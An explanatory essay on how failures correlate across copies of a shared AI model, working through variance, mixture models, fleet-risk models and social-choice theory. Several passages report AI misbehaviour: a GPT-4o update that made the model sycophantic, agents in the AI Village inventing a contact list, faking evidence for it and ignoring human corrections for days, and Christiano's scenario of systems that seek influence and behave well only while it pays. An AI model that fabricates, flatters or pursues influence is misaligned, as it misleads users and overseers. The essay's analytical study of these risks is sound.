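# Correlated failures among copies of one AI model: individual risk, aggregate risk and social choice

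## One model, many users: the risk to each and the risk to all

After training, an AI model such as the one behind a chatbot or coding assistant consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is very expensive and copying is nearly free, so a developer trains a model once and runs many copies of it. This lets developers spread the cost of training over millions of copies, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact. One copy may be helping with a tax return while another explains a prescription, but both run on the same weights.

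If a million people consult copies of one model, a single flaw can give all of them bad advice in the same week, whereas a million different advisers would mostly make different mistakes on different days. Each person's chance of getting bad advice may be the same in both cases, but the chance that a large part of the population gets bad advice together is much higher with the shared model. Welfare economists, insurers and computer security researchers all faced versions of this problem before AI developers did.

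### Why copies fail together

A shared fault is a single cause that makes many copies fail together. The most direct kind is in the model's weights. If training leaves a model prone to giving a wrong answer about how two drugs interact, every copy is prone to it, so every user who asks about those drugs runs the same risk.

Updates can also make copies fail together, because a developer usually changes a model for all its users at about the same time. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, and the company reversed it a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI, cites this as a deliberate change with effects the developer did not want.

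Copies also depend on the same companies and machines. The insurance report puts three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) at 80% of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms build products on. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. An outage at one of those companies can stop copies of several different models. Disruption can also occur without a technical fault. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a regulator who pulls a model from the market simultaneously affects every business that deployed it.

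Shared inputs, like shared weights, can cause correlated failures. Systems that read the same misleading news item may all draw the same wrong conclusion. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI agents in financial markets, found that misleading information synchronised failures even across models from different companies, so using another supplier's model does not always make failures independent.

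Some industry practices reduce the risk of correlated failure. Providers maintain several families of model with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from a rival provider ready to take over. The backup is a good defence against an outage, which everyone notices, but a weaker one against a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers, because nothing prompts the switch. Copies of a model also do not behave identically, because users ask different questions and the software commonly chooses its words partly at random, so a flaw may surface for one user and not for the next. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes the same point about hiring software, that a decision procedure shared by every firm need not be deterministic.

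### Two policies with the same odds

A simple comparison in Al-Najjar and Pomatto's *Aggregate Risk and the Pareto Principle* (2018) isolates the effect of correlation. Two policies each give every member of a large population either a good outcome or a bad one. Under policy A, one coin toss decides whether everyone gets the good outcome or everyone gets the bad one. Under policy B, each person has a separate toss.

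Micro risk is the probability distribution of one user's outcome. It is the same under both policies, since the chance of the bad outcome is one half under each, so someone who cares only about their own outcome has no reason to prefer either. Macro risk, or aggregate risk, is the probability distribution of the total or average outcome across all users, and it differs greatly between the policies. In a group of ten, policy A gives everyone the bad outcome half the time, while policy B does so once in 1,024 times. In a group of a thousand, the expected number of people with the bad outcome is 500 under both policies, but policy A harms either everyone or nobody. Policy B harms between 450 and 550 people in more than 99 cases out of 100, and the chance that it harms 600 or more is below one in a billion.

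The risk in policy B is idiosyncratic, meaning that it strikes people independently, so it averages out in a large group, while the risk in policy A does not. Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely one user's failure is tied to another's. It is 0 under policy B and 1 under policy A, where either everyone fails or no one does. Users of a real model fall somewhere between. A market in which three providers hold 80% is more like tossing a few coins, each for a very large group, than tossing one coin for everybody. Failures at different providers may also be linked through shared inputs and cloud companies.

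One can judge a policy ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by the outcomes themselves. Ex ante, each person faces the same even chance under A and B. Ex post, the policies differ sharply, because A leaves everybody in the same position and B splits the population into a lucky half and an unlucky half. Al-Najjar and Pomatto, who build a theorem on the example, observe that a policy maker might reasonably prefer either policy. Policy A's results are more equitable, while policy B protects society from a uniformly bad outcome and lets the policy maker predict the overall result almost exactly, though not who will be lucky.

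With an AI model, the single coin has often landed already. The weights either contain a flaw or don't when training ends, and users don't know which. This doesn't affect the ex-ante view, because prospects depend on what people know. But the developer can sometimes look at the coin by testing the model before a million people rely on it, which would be impractical for a million separate advisers. Moving everyone onto one model can therefore change each person's odds, since a popular model may get more scrutiny and quicker repairs than any of the alternatives it displaces. The two-coin example holds micro risk fixed to isolate the part of the problem that remains when nobody is individually worse off.

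### Shared fault and contagion

Many systems can also fail through contagion, in which one failure causes the next even if the systems share no flaw. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that then came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

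The mistake began with one agent and spread through a shared folder, so removing the file early might well have stopped it. A shared fault can't be stopped this way. Correcting one copy's wrong answer about a drug does nothing for the other people who ask, because their copies had the error from the start and didn't get it from the first one. A rough test for a shared fault is whether the systems would still have failed if they had been unable to communicate.

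Remedies differ accordingly. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve researchers who carry ideas from bank supervision over to fleets of AI agents, model both mechanisms. For contagion they use a standard result about random networks. Suppose each agent has links to *c* others on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along any one link with probability *q*. What matters is the product, β = *cq*. If β is below 1, the outbreak fizzles out after reaching a handful of agents. If β is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a fraction *S* of the whole fleet, where *S* solves

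*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*).

With four links each and an even chance of transmission, β is 2 and *S* is about 80%. Cutting the chance of transmission to one in five brings β down to 0.8, and large outbreaks stop. Dividing the fleet into ten sealed groups also works: an outbreak that starts in one place then reaches at most about 8% of the agents. (An attacker who can start outbreaks in all ten groups at once gets the 80% back.)

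A shared fault has no such threshold. Nagaraj and Lee model it as a common shock, a random event that raises the harm from every agent exposed to it. In their model, isolating the groups or adding more agents does not reduce the average harm per agent when the shock comes. The only ways to reduce it are to make the fault less likely or less harmful, or to have fewer agents depend on the same AI model. Because the parameters are illustrative, their work shows which measures act on which mechanism, but not how large either danger is in practice.

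Real episodes can easily involve both common causes and contagion. An attack that works on one copy will probably work on the next, so a shared model raises *q* and makes contagion easier. Errors with a common origin can also set off further failures through institutions that rely on the model; *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this can happen without any AI directing the process. The two-coin example involves only common causes, since Policy A produces its all-or-nothing result even among people who never meet.

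### From corn to foundation models

Monoculture, the usual word for dependence on one variety, comes from farming. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 16% of the United States corn crop, a loss worth about $8 billion in current dollars. According to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024), seed companies had produced most of that year's hybrid seed with a single type of cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus), and a new race of the fungus was extremely virulent on plants that carried it. The epidemic involved both a shared fault and contagion, since the plants had a common weakness but the fungus still had to spread from field to field. It was less extreme than policy A because most of the crop survived and the epidemic lasted only one year.

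*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the comparison to computer security, arguing that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. The report's most useful point is that spare machines protect well against random breakdowns, because two machines seldom break down by chance on the same day, but give little protection against an attack on a weakness that all the machines share. It warned that "monocultures create aggregated risk like nothing else" and recommended that society run more than one kind of operating system. The report came from an industry association that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, so its policy conclusions should be treated with caution, but the argument about redundancy holds without them.

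Hedden and Raghavan warn against settling any question by analogy with crops. In hiring, which they study, if there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether the employers share one ranking algorithm or use 90 different ones. Sharing an algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. The analogy with crops fits only where the total number of failures can change, as it can with wrong medical advice or corrupted files, because one person's good answer does not use up another's.

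An early and influential statement of this worry in AI safety is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which imagines an economy that has come to rely on automated systems, some of which learned in training to seek influence. These systems would behave well as long as it benefited them. Eventually, Christiano wrote, society would reach a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", and the incentive to behave well would disappear for all of them at once. The essay describes the catastrophe as a cascade. A war or a cyberattack throws a few systems off course, their failures enlarge the disturbance, and more systems meet conditions unlike those of their training and fail in turn. The story thus includes both a common cause and contagion, which Christiano does not separate. The scenario also does not require the systems to be copies of one model, since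 what they share is the pressure of training and the moment at which their incentives change.

Hammond and colleagues made the distinction more clearly six years later. Their taxonomy has one entry for "error propagation", which covers information and instructions that degrade as they pass between agents, and another for "homogeneity and correlated failures". They argue that because few organisations can afford to build the most capable models, many agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones and inherit their security holes, biases and ways of failing. Overlapping training data and training on other models' output could make even separately built models more alike. They concede in a footnote that newer developers had recently produced strong models more cheaply, which would weaken the argument from cost. They give reasons to expect correlated failures but do not estimate how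 much this similarity raises the chance of a mass failure.

The first questions are how much a given degree of correlation adds to the chance of very large losses, and how correlated the failures of actual models are. Another question is about consent. If every user, knowing the odds, would accept policy A as readily as policy B, it is not obvious what standing anyone has to object on behalf of them all, or whether accepting a risk to oneself amounts to accepting the risk to everyone. The last question is what sharing losses can do. Under policy B the lucky half can compensate the unlucky half, but under policy A a bad coin flip means everyone loses, so no one is in a position to compensate the others.

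## How correlation changes the distribution of total harm

To measure the cases between the two coin-toss policies, suppose that each of *n* users of a model has the same chance *p* of suffering a harmful failure in a year, and that the failures of any two users have correlation ρ. Let *K* be the number of users who suffer a failure. A higher ρ widens the spread of *K* without changing its average. Its effect on the worst cases depends on the source of the correlation.

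### Mean, variance and effective number

The expected number of failures is *np*, whatever the value of ρ, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts are correlated. If 10,000 people each face a 1% chance of failure, the expected number of failures is 100, whether they share one model or use 10,000 different ones. A regulator who compares average failure rates will see no difference between the two cases.

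The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, does change. For a single user it is *p*(1 − *p*). Each pair of users adds a covariance, which by the definition of correlation is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, counting each in both orders, so

Var(*K*) = *np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *n*, which is why a small correlation can dominate in a large group. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share of users who fail:

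Var(*K*/*n*) = *p*(1 − *p*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

As the group grows, the term (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks towards zero but ρ does not change, so the variance of the failing share cannot fall below ρ*p*(1 − *p*), however many people use the model. If the correlation differs between pairs of users, the average over all pairs replaces ρ. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies the same decomposition to AI traders, whose separate errors cancel out as more traders are added, while their shared error continues to affect the price.

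Another way to express the floor is to ask how many independent users would produce the same variance. With *m* independent users the variance of the share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, and setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians have used this quantity since the 1960s, because a pollster learns less from ten members of one household than from ten strangers. Researchers now use it for panels of AI models that grade other models' work. As *n* grows, the effective number levels off at 1/ρ. *RoPoLL* (2026) calls this a saturation law. It found a correlation of about 0.49 on two of its datasets, which means a panel of any size is worth at most about two independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives a true ratio of variances only if every judge's errors have the same variance. Users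 who all have the same *p* meet that condition.

### Ten thousand users

Among 10,000 users who each have a 1% chance of failure in a given year, the expected number of failures is 100. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of *K* is about 10, and between 70 and 130 users suffer a failure in nearly every year. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 223, and the failure rate varies as much as it would among only about 20 independent users. With a million users, the equivalent number would still be about 20.

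A correlation of 0.05 is easy to overlook. It means that if one user has a failure, any other user's chance of failure rises from 1% to about 6%. Even at ρ = 0.0001, the variance of *K* is double what it would be under independence, yet any given pair of users fails together 1.01 times in 10,000 instead of once. Detecting that difference directly would take hundreds of millions of paired trials. Testing two copies side by side can therefore miss a correlation that matters a good deal to the whole population.

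Splitting the users among several models lowers the floor. If three models each serve a third of the 10,000 users, failures have a correlation of 0.05 within each third, and the models' faults are independent, the average correlation over all pairs drops to about 0.017. The standard deviation falls from 223 to about 129, and the effective number rises to about 60. These gains depend entirely on the three models' faults being independent.

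### The mixture model

The number of failures, *K*, has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 223. Because *K* can't go below zero, its distribution can't be symmetric around the mean. Many years must have few failures, and some must have a great many. ρ alone doesn't determine how often the very bad years occur or how bad they are.

A mixture model makes this explicit by generating failures in two steps. The first step draws a common state, such as whether this year's update contains a flaw, which fixes a failure rate θ for all users. In the second, each user experiences a failure independently with probability θ. Al-Najjar and Pomatto use the same construction for public policies. In their example, whether a drug works is common to all patients, and how each patient fares after that is individual luck. They also cite a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that if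 swapping users in an unlimited population never changes the probabilities, the outcomes must follow some mixture of this kind.

The correlation comes from the variation in θ. In a given state, two users both fail with probability θ². Averaging over states and subtracting *p*² leaves the variance of θ, so

ρ = Var(θ)/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

If θ never varies, failures are independent. In a large group, individual luck in the second step nearly averages out, and the share of users who experience a failure is very close to θ. The distribution of total harm therefore depends almost entirely on the distribution of the common state.

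Suppose half of each user's 1% risk comes from a shared fault. There is a 0.5% chance that the fault is present and all 10,000 users fail. Otherwise, each user fails independently with a probability of about 0.5%, so each user's total risk is still 1%. The correlation is about 0.5, the standard deviation is about 700, and the effective number is 2. If failures were independent, the chance of more than 200 in a year would be below one in a billion billion. When half the risk is shared, that chance is 0.5%, and in every such year all 10,000 users fail.

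In the other 199 years out of 200, about 50 people suffer a failure, half as many as under independence. Anyone comparing track records from those years would conclude that the shared model is twice as safe as a collection of separate ones. The chance that ten years pass without the fault appearing is about 95%. A good record over an ordinary period therefore provides evidence about the second step of the mixture but very little about the first.

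Two systems can have the same *p* and ρ but very different risks of disaster. The table compares independent failures with three mixtures for 10,000 users. In every row, each user's chance of failure is 1%, so the expected number of failures is 100. The three mixtures all have ρ = 0.05.

| How failures arise | Standard deviation | More than 200 fail | More than 1,000 fail | More than 5,000 fail |
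|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | negligible | negligible | negligible |
| A mild fault in 17% of years gives everyone a 6% chance; no failures in other years | 223 | 17% | negligible | negligible |
| The failure rate varies smoothly from year to year (a beta distribution) | 223 | 15% | 1.3% | under 1 in 10 million |
| In 5% of years all users share one outcome; otherwise independently | 223 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

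Researchers who model AI systems have used both of the last two forms. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the smooth version for a model that judges the same item many times. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), which studies teams of agents built on one model, uses the all-or-nothing version, partly because it is easy to solve. The choice may not matter much for the average quality of a team's answers, but it greatly changes the chance of a catastrophe. Under the smooth version, the failure of half the population is almost impossible, while under the all-or-nothing version the whole population fails in one year out of 2,000.

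Banks have the same problem with loans, which tend to default together in a recession. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, examined how the distribution of the common state affects mixture models of default. Kuhn (2004), in *Tails of Credit Default Portfolios*, held fixed the probability of default and the correlation of the hidden variables behind it, and still found "a completely different tail behavior" from one model to the next. According to *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (2024), the Gaussian copula, a standard formula for linking defaults, fails to reproduce how defaults cluster. Estimating ρ for an AI model is therefore not enough to determine the distribution of total harm, which also depends on what kinds of common fault are possible and how many users each would reach.

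*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* estimates ρ separately for correct and incorrect items. Pooling them would make an accurate model look heavily correlated merely because it reliably accepts correct items and rejects incorrect ones.

### When damage grows faster than the number of failures

If every failure does the same amount of damage, expected damage is proportional to *np*, and correlation does not change it. Someone who cared only about expected damage would then have no reason to object to a shared model. But damage is often not proportional to the number of failures, because the people and equipment available to repair it are limited.

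If a support team can help 100 people a day and *K* people need help at once, the last of them waits *K*/100 days. The average wait is half that, so the total is *K*²/200 days. A hundred failures cause 50 days of waiting in total and 10,000 cause 500,000, so 100 times as many failures cause 10,000 times as much waiting. The expected total is the square of the mean of *K* plus its variance, all divided by 200, so a larger variance directly increases the expected harm. With independent failures, the expected total for the 10,000 users is about 50 days, even if all the year's failures fall on one day. It is about 300 days at ρ = 0.05 and about 2,500 with the shared fault.

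Other damage curves would give different numbers, but if each additional failure does at least as much damage as the one before, a mixture never has lower expected damage than independent failures with the same *p*. (The damage curve is then convex, and the result follows from Jensen's inequality.) This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* makes the same argument for computer networks. When many machines run the same software, one weakness can bring them down together, so repairs take longer and the network loses more working time. In the paper's model, diversifying the software lowers the expected loss, which gives even a risk-neutral firm a reason to pay for it. Diversifying an investment portfolio, by contrast, leaves the expected loss unchanged and so appeals only to people who dislike risk.

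That payment might, for example, fund the use of three models instead of one. If each has its own independent 0.5% chance of a fault that hits all its users, the chance of some mass failure in a year roughly triples, to 1.5%. But each such event reaches about 3,300 people instead of 10,000, and the chance of losing all three models at once is about one in eight million. Expected waiting falls from about 2,500 days to about 870, although anyone counting only incidents would think matters had got worse.

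Damage can also level off as more failures occur together. A tax office might fine one person who files late because of bad advice, but extend the deadline if 10,000 people do the same. Where institutions respond to mass failures this way, correlation can lower the expected harm. This seems less common than the case of the overloaded support team, because it requires an institution with the power to waive the loss.

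### One repair for everyone

Sharing a model can make failures easier to investigate and fix, an advantage the calculation so far leaves out. A single investigation can explain every failure caused by a shared fault, and one corrected version can reach all users through the same channel that delivered the fault. A hundred independent failures may have a hundred different causes, each needing its own investigation.

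How much this helps depends mostly on how quickly the developer finds and fixes the flaw. Suppose that a flaw gives wrong advice to each person who raises a certain topic, and that the 10,000 users raise it at a rate of 100 a day. If the developer fixes it after three days, it has harmed 300 people instead of 10,000. Each user's risk over the year drops from 1% to about 0.52%, so quick repair reduces both micro risk and macro risk. Separate advisers with separate flaws don't offer this benefit, because discovering one adviser's mistake doesn't help the others' clients.

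In the support-team example, suppose that victims learn of the error only when the flaw is discovered, so they all join the queue together. If the developer fixes the flaw on the third day, expected waiting is about 16 days, compared with 50 days for independent failures. The two are equal if the flaw goes unnoticed until about day 12, and after that the shared model does worse. The example is invented, but it shows that whether sharing a model is better can depend on how quickly the developer notices mistakes, even if the probability of a fault stays the same.

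If a bad update reaches every user on the same morning, the developer has no early cases to learn from and no time to react. Developers can gain time by releasing an update to a small share of users first (staged rollout) and keeping the old version ready to restore. Nagaraj and Lee include both in their example of agents that write and deploy software. Restoring the old version ends an outage, but it does not bring back a deleted database or help someone who has already acted on bad medical advice. Even after a single repair to the weights, there may be 10,000 consequences left to repair. A correction also goes to everyone at once, so a hasty one can introduce a new shared fault.

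### A model of a fleet of agents

Nagaraj and Lee develop these ideas furthest for AI. In the simplest version of their fleet model each agent's harm is the sum of a common shock and an individual term. The shock does harm *M* to every agent with probability *s*, and does nothing the rest of the time. The individual terms are independent across agents and have average μ. They judge the fleet by its expected shortfall, which is the average harm per agent in the worst cases, for instance the worst 5%. If *w* is the share of cases that counts as worst, and *s* is no larger than *w*, the expected shortfall of a very large fleet approaches

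*Ms*/*w* + μ.

The formula does not include the size of the fleet. In the worked example, *M* is 1, *s* is 3%, μ is 0.15 and *w* is 5%, so the expected harm per agent is 0.18. The shock is present in three fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the average harm per agent in those cases is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, about four times the expected harm. In simulations of fleets of up to 2,048 agents, this average settled at 0.752. Without a common shock, it would fall to 0.15 as the fleet grew. The average also depends on the cutoff. The shock is present in all of the worst 1% of cases, so a 1% cutoff would give 1.15.

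In a second simulation, of agents that handle customer accounts, Nagaraj and Lee calculate the reserve per agent needed to cover losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needs $2,245. The reserve falls to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, and to $782, about five times as much, in a fleet of 256 that share a base model. Nagaraj and Lee describe the shared fleet as earning essentially no credit for diversification. This overstates their result, because pooling still cuts the shared fleet's reserve by about 65%, compared with 93% for independent agents. The shared fleet benefits from size because much of the variation in each agent's losses is independent of the others, but its reserve per agent can't approach the expected loss of $59.

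Backup agents on the same model average out only the individual terms. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar claim about detection: reviewing actions afterwards helps with individual and reversible harm but not with irreversible harm from a common cause. They derive a floor for the irreversible part, 0.304 with their example values, and show that detection does not change it. Halving the share of agents exposed to the shock lowers the floor to 0.157, and making the harmful action harder to perform lowers it in the same way.

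The result about detection has weaker support than the result about fleet size, because it follows almost directly from the assumption that detective controls act only after an irreversible action is complete. Real monitoring can sometimes stop an action before it finishes, or catch a fault in the first 1% of users and protect the other 99%. The model reasonably classifies a staged rollout as reducing the exposed share rather than as detection, but it would be wrong to conclude that detection fails in practice, since staged rollout depends on detecting faults early.

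The model also shows how correlation can arise among agents that don't share an AI model. Suppose agents respond to one another, so that each picks up a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers. A constant λ multiplies the effect of any common shock by 1/(1 − λ), which is 2.5 when λ is 0.6. If λ is higher in stressful conditions than in calm ones, the harm done by different agents rises and falls together even if every agent runs on a different AI model and has only individual shocks. With λ at 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 in stressful ones, expected harm is about 0.17 and expected shortfall is about 0.29. Buying AI models from different suppliers would not reduce this kind of correlation. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested whether agents defer to one another more under stress.

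They ask readers to take all these figures as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". The close match between simulation and formula confirms the algebra, but both rest on the same assumptions about common shocks, so the match is not evidence that a real fleet has a shock probability near 3%. The quantity that matters most is also the hardest to estimate, because a company may have seen only one fleet-wide failure, or none. More data of the usual kind would not fully solve the problem. If total harm varies more than independent failures would allow, the cause could be a shared fault, contagion or agents copying one another, and researchers cannot tell which from the totals alone. Nagaraj and Lee suggest deliberately varying which agents can communicate and observing whether their failures still coincide.

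## If everyone accepts the risk, should society accept it?

Even if correlation doesn't change expected harm, someone choosing for the whole population might prefer policy B, where each person has a separate coin toss, to policy A, where one toss decides everyone's outcome. The standard argument against that preference comes from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

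Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among gambles follow expected utility theory. Under this theory, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. These numbers already account for any dislike of risk. If someone prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, their utility for $50 is higher than the average of their utilities for $0 and $100.

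Harsanyi made the same assumption about whoever chooses for society, whom economists call the social planner. The planner has a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each complete description of how everyone fares. The ex-ante Pareto principle links the planner's preferences to those of the individuals. Under this principle, if everyone prefers one risky prospect to another, the planner should prefer it too, and if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the planner must be indifferent as well.

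Together, these assumptions imply that *U* is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

*U* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ + a constant,

where none of the weights λ is negative. The reasoning starts from ties. Since the planner must be indifferent whenever everyone else is, the planner's rating of a gamble can depend only on the list of individuals' expected utilities. Now let a coin toss decide between two gambles. Each individual's expected utility for the combination lies halfway between their values for the two gambles, and the planner's lies halfway too, because the planner also maximises expected utility. The same is true of a coin with any bias. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves this way under every possible mixture, and the Pareto principle rules out negative weights. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained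 a mistake, but several later authors supplied correct ones.

A weighted sum ranks policy A and policy B equally. With a utility of 1 for the good outcome and 0 for the bad one, the sum has the same average under both policies, whatever the weights, because correlation doesn't affect the average of a sum. The Pareto principle alone implies the same ranking, since each individual is indifferent between the two policies. The theorem also implies that the planner can't treat a disaster as any worse than the sum of the losses to the people in it.

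*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) objects to this because Harsanyi's assumptions leave the planner exactly as averse to risk as the individuals are, even for a gamble that affects only one person's money. It argues that people should be more careful when acting for society than in their own affairs. That would justify extra caution about every risk, including independent ones. Aggregate risk aversion is narrower. It means preferring independent risks to correlated ones when each individual's own risk is the same either way.

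The Pareto principle also causes problems when people disagree about probabilities, as users of an AI model may well do about the chance of a hidden flaw. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers a group in which each member finds certain probability estimates most plausible, but no estimate is on every member's list. A planner who keeps the ordinary Pareto principle must then give some members' preferences no weight, even if the estimates differ only slightly. The arguments that follow avoid this problem by assuming that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

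### Limiting the Pareto principle to independent risks

Al-Najjar and Pomatto keep expected utility for individuals and for the planner, but apply the Pareto principle to fewer choices. They call a lottery independent if one person's outcome carries no information about anyone else's. Different people may face different odds, and an outcome that is certain for everyone also counts as an independent lottery. They then make three assumptions:

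- Restricted Pareto: if everyone finds one independent lottery at least as good as another, the planner does too.
- Strict Pareto: suppose each person independently receives either their best or their worst outcome, with the same odds for all. The planner strictly prefers better odds.
- Anonymity: suppose one group receives its best outcomes and everyone else receives their worst. The planner cares how large a share of the population the favoured group is, but not who belongs to it.

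Scale each person's utility to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Al-Najjar and Pomatto prove that, in an infinitely large population, a planner satisfies the three assumptions if and only if

*U* = ϕ(average utility),

where ϕ is some strictly increasing function.

The proof begins with cases where part of the population gets its best outcome and the rest gets its worst. By anonymity, the planner's rating of such a case depends only on the share of people who are well off, and the function ϕ gives the rating for each share. Any other outcome can be converted into such a case. A person whose outcome has utility 0.7 is instead given a 70% chance of their best outcome and a 30% chance of their worst, and everyone else's outcome is replaced in the same way, with independent draws. Each person is indifferent to the replacement, and both prospects are independent lotteries,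 so by restricted Pareto the planner is indifferent too. In an infinite population, the share of people who get their best outcome after the replacement is certain to equal the original average utility. The planner's rating of the original outcome is therefore ϕ of that average.

The certainty in the last step comes from the law of large numbers, which also explains why ϕ has no effect on choices among independent lotteries. Suppose one policy gives each person an independent 60% chance of the good outcome and another gives each an independent 50% chance. The average utility is certain to be 0.6 under the first and 0.5 under the second. Since ϕ is increasing, ϕ(0.6) is larger than ϕ(0.5) whatever its shape, so the planner makes the same choice as a utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total utility.

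A common cause makes the average uncertain, so the planner must average ϕ over the average's possible values. Policy A then has a value of ½ϕ(1) + ½ϕ(0), and policy B has a value of ϕ(½). Depending on ϕ, the planner may prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent.

| ϕ for an average utility of *x* | Value of policy A | Value of policy B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.50 | 0.50 | Indifferent |
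| √*x* | 0.50 | 0.71 | B |
| *x*² | 0.50 | 0.25 | A |

The square root is concave (its graph bends downwards). The planner gains 0.29 if the average rises from one half to 1 but loses 0.71 if it falls from one half to 0, so the planner prefers a certain average of one half to an even chance of 0 or 1. Al-Najjar and Pomatto prove that the planner is averse to aggregate risk exactly when ϕ is concave. If ϕ is convex, like the square, the planner prefers that a single coin toss decide everyone's outcome.

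This gives a way to measure how much a shared fault matters. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, half of each person's 1% risk comes from a fault that would hit everybody. A planner whose ϕ is the square root would rate that model the same as separate advisers who each fail independently about 1.5% of the time. If the users are split among three models with independent faults, the figure drops to about 1.05%. If instead the fault is mild, raising everyone's risk to 6% in about one year out of six, the figure is 1.01%, barely above the actual failure rate of 1%. Al-Najjar and Pomatto note that Manski and Tetenov, who used the same formula in 2007 to study the choice of medical treatments, found support for giving different patients different treatments to hedge against a common error.

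Any ϕ that isn't a straight line breaks the full Pareto principle. Imagine a common cause that leaves average utility at *x* with probability α and at *y* otherwise. An independent lottery can give every individual the same odds, and its average utility is then certain to be α*x* + (1 − α)*y*. Since everyone is indifferent between the two, the full principle would require

αϕ(*x*) + (1 − α)ϕ(*y*) = ϕ(α*x* + (1 − α)*y*)

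for every *x*, *y* and α. Only a straight line satisfies that equation, and a straight line takes the planner back to Harsanyi's sum.

The assumption of an infinite population is mostly a convenience. With ten people, a planner using the square root gives policy B a value of 0.697 instead of 0.707. This planner would prefer a policy that gave all ten a certain outcome of utility 0.5, worth 0.707, although everyone is indifferent and both policies are independent. That violates restricted Pareto, but Al-Najjar and Pomatto prove that the largest possible violation shrinks to zero as the population grows, provided that the slope of ϕ is continuous. (The square root has an infinite slope at zero, so it falls just outside their condition, but the error in this example shrinks as well. With a thousand people it is below 0.0001.)

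Al-Najjar and Pomatto also show that the planner need not maximise expected utility. The formula for *U* still holds if the planner ranks certain outcomes consistently and treats a lottery whose results are all equally good as if it were any one of them. The planner may then combine the possible values of *U* in other ways, for instance by taking their average and subtracting something for their variance. Such a planner would avoid correlated risk even if ϕ were a straight line. They also replace anonymity, in another variant, with weaker conditions that let the planner give some groups more weight than others, as Harsanyi's theorem does.

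These results show that a planner can be averse to aggregate risk without contradiction while agreeing with utilitarians about every certain outcome and every independent risk. The same assumptions also allow a planner to be indifferent to correlation or to seek it out, so they do not settle whether anyone ought to be averse to aggregate risk. In an earlier paper on choice under aggregate uncertainty, Al-Najjar and Pomatto argued that their framework supports precautionary measures that penalise policies for exposure to correlation. But the size of the penalty depends on ϕ, which the axioms do not determine.

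### Correlation as a form of equality

A concern for equality, by contrast, can favour correlated risks. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) describes two people who start out equally well off. One policy gives 900 units of well-being to one of them, chosen at random, and nothing to the other. A second policy gives each of them 400 for certain. Both would choose the uncertain policy, which is worth 450 to each on average. A planner who dislikes inequality in outcomes might choose the certain one, because the uncertain policy always leaves one person 900 units ahead. The paper proves that every measure of social welfare that favours equality, when applied to outcomes, must conflict with the ex-ante Pareto principle in some cases. If a single coin toss gave either both people 900 units or neither of them anything, each person's prospects would be the same as under the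 uncertain policy, but the two would always end up equal.

*Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) describes a small version of policies A and B. A boat with four passengers is sinking, and its lifeboat is designed for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that exactly two people die, or put all four in the lifeboat, which then has an even chance of sinking with everyone aboard. Either way, each passenger has an even chance of survival. Someone who most wants to avoid a catastrophe would draw lots, while someone who thinks it fairer for people to share a fate would put everyone in the lifeboat.

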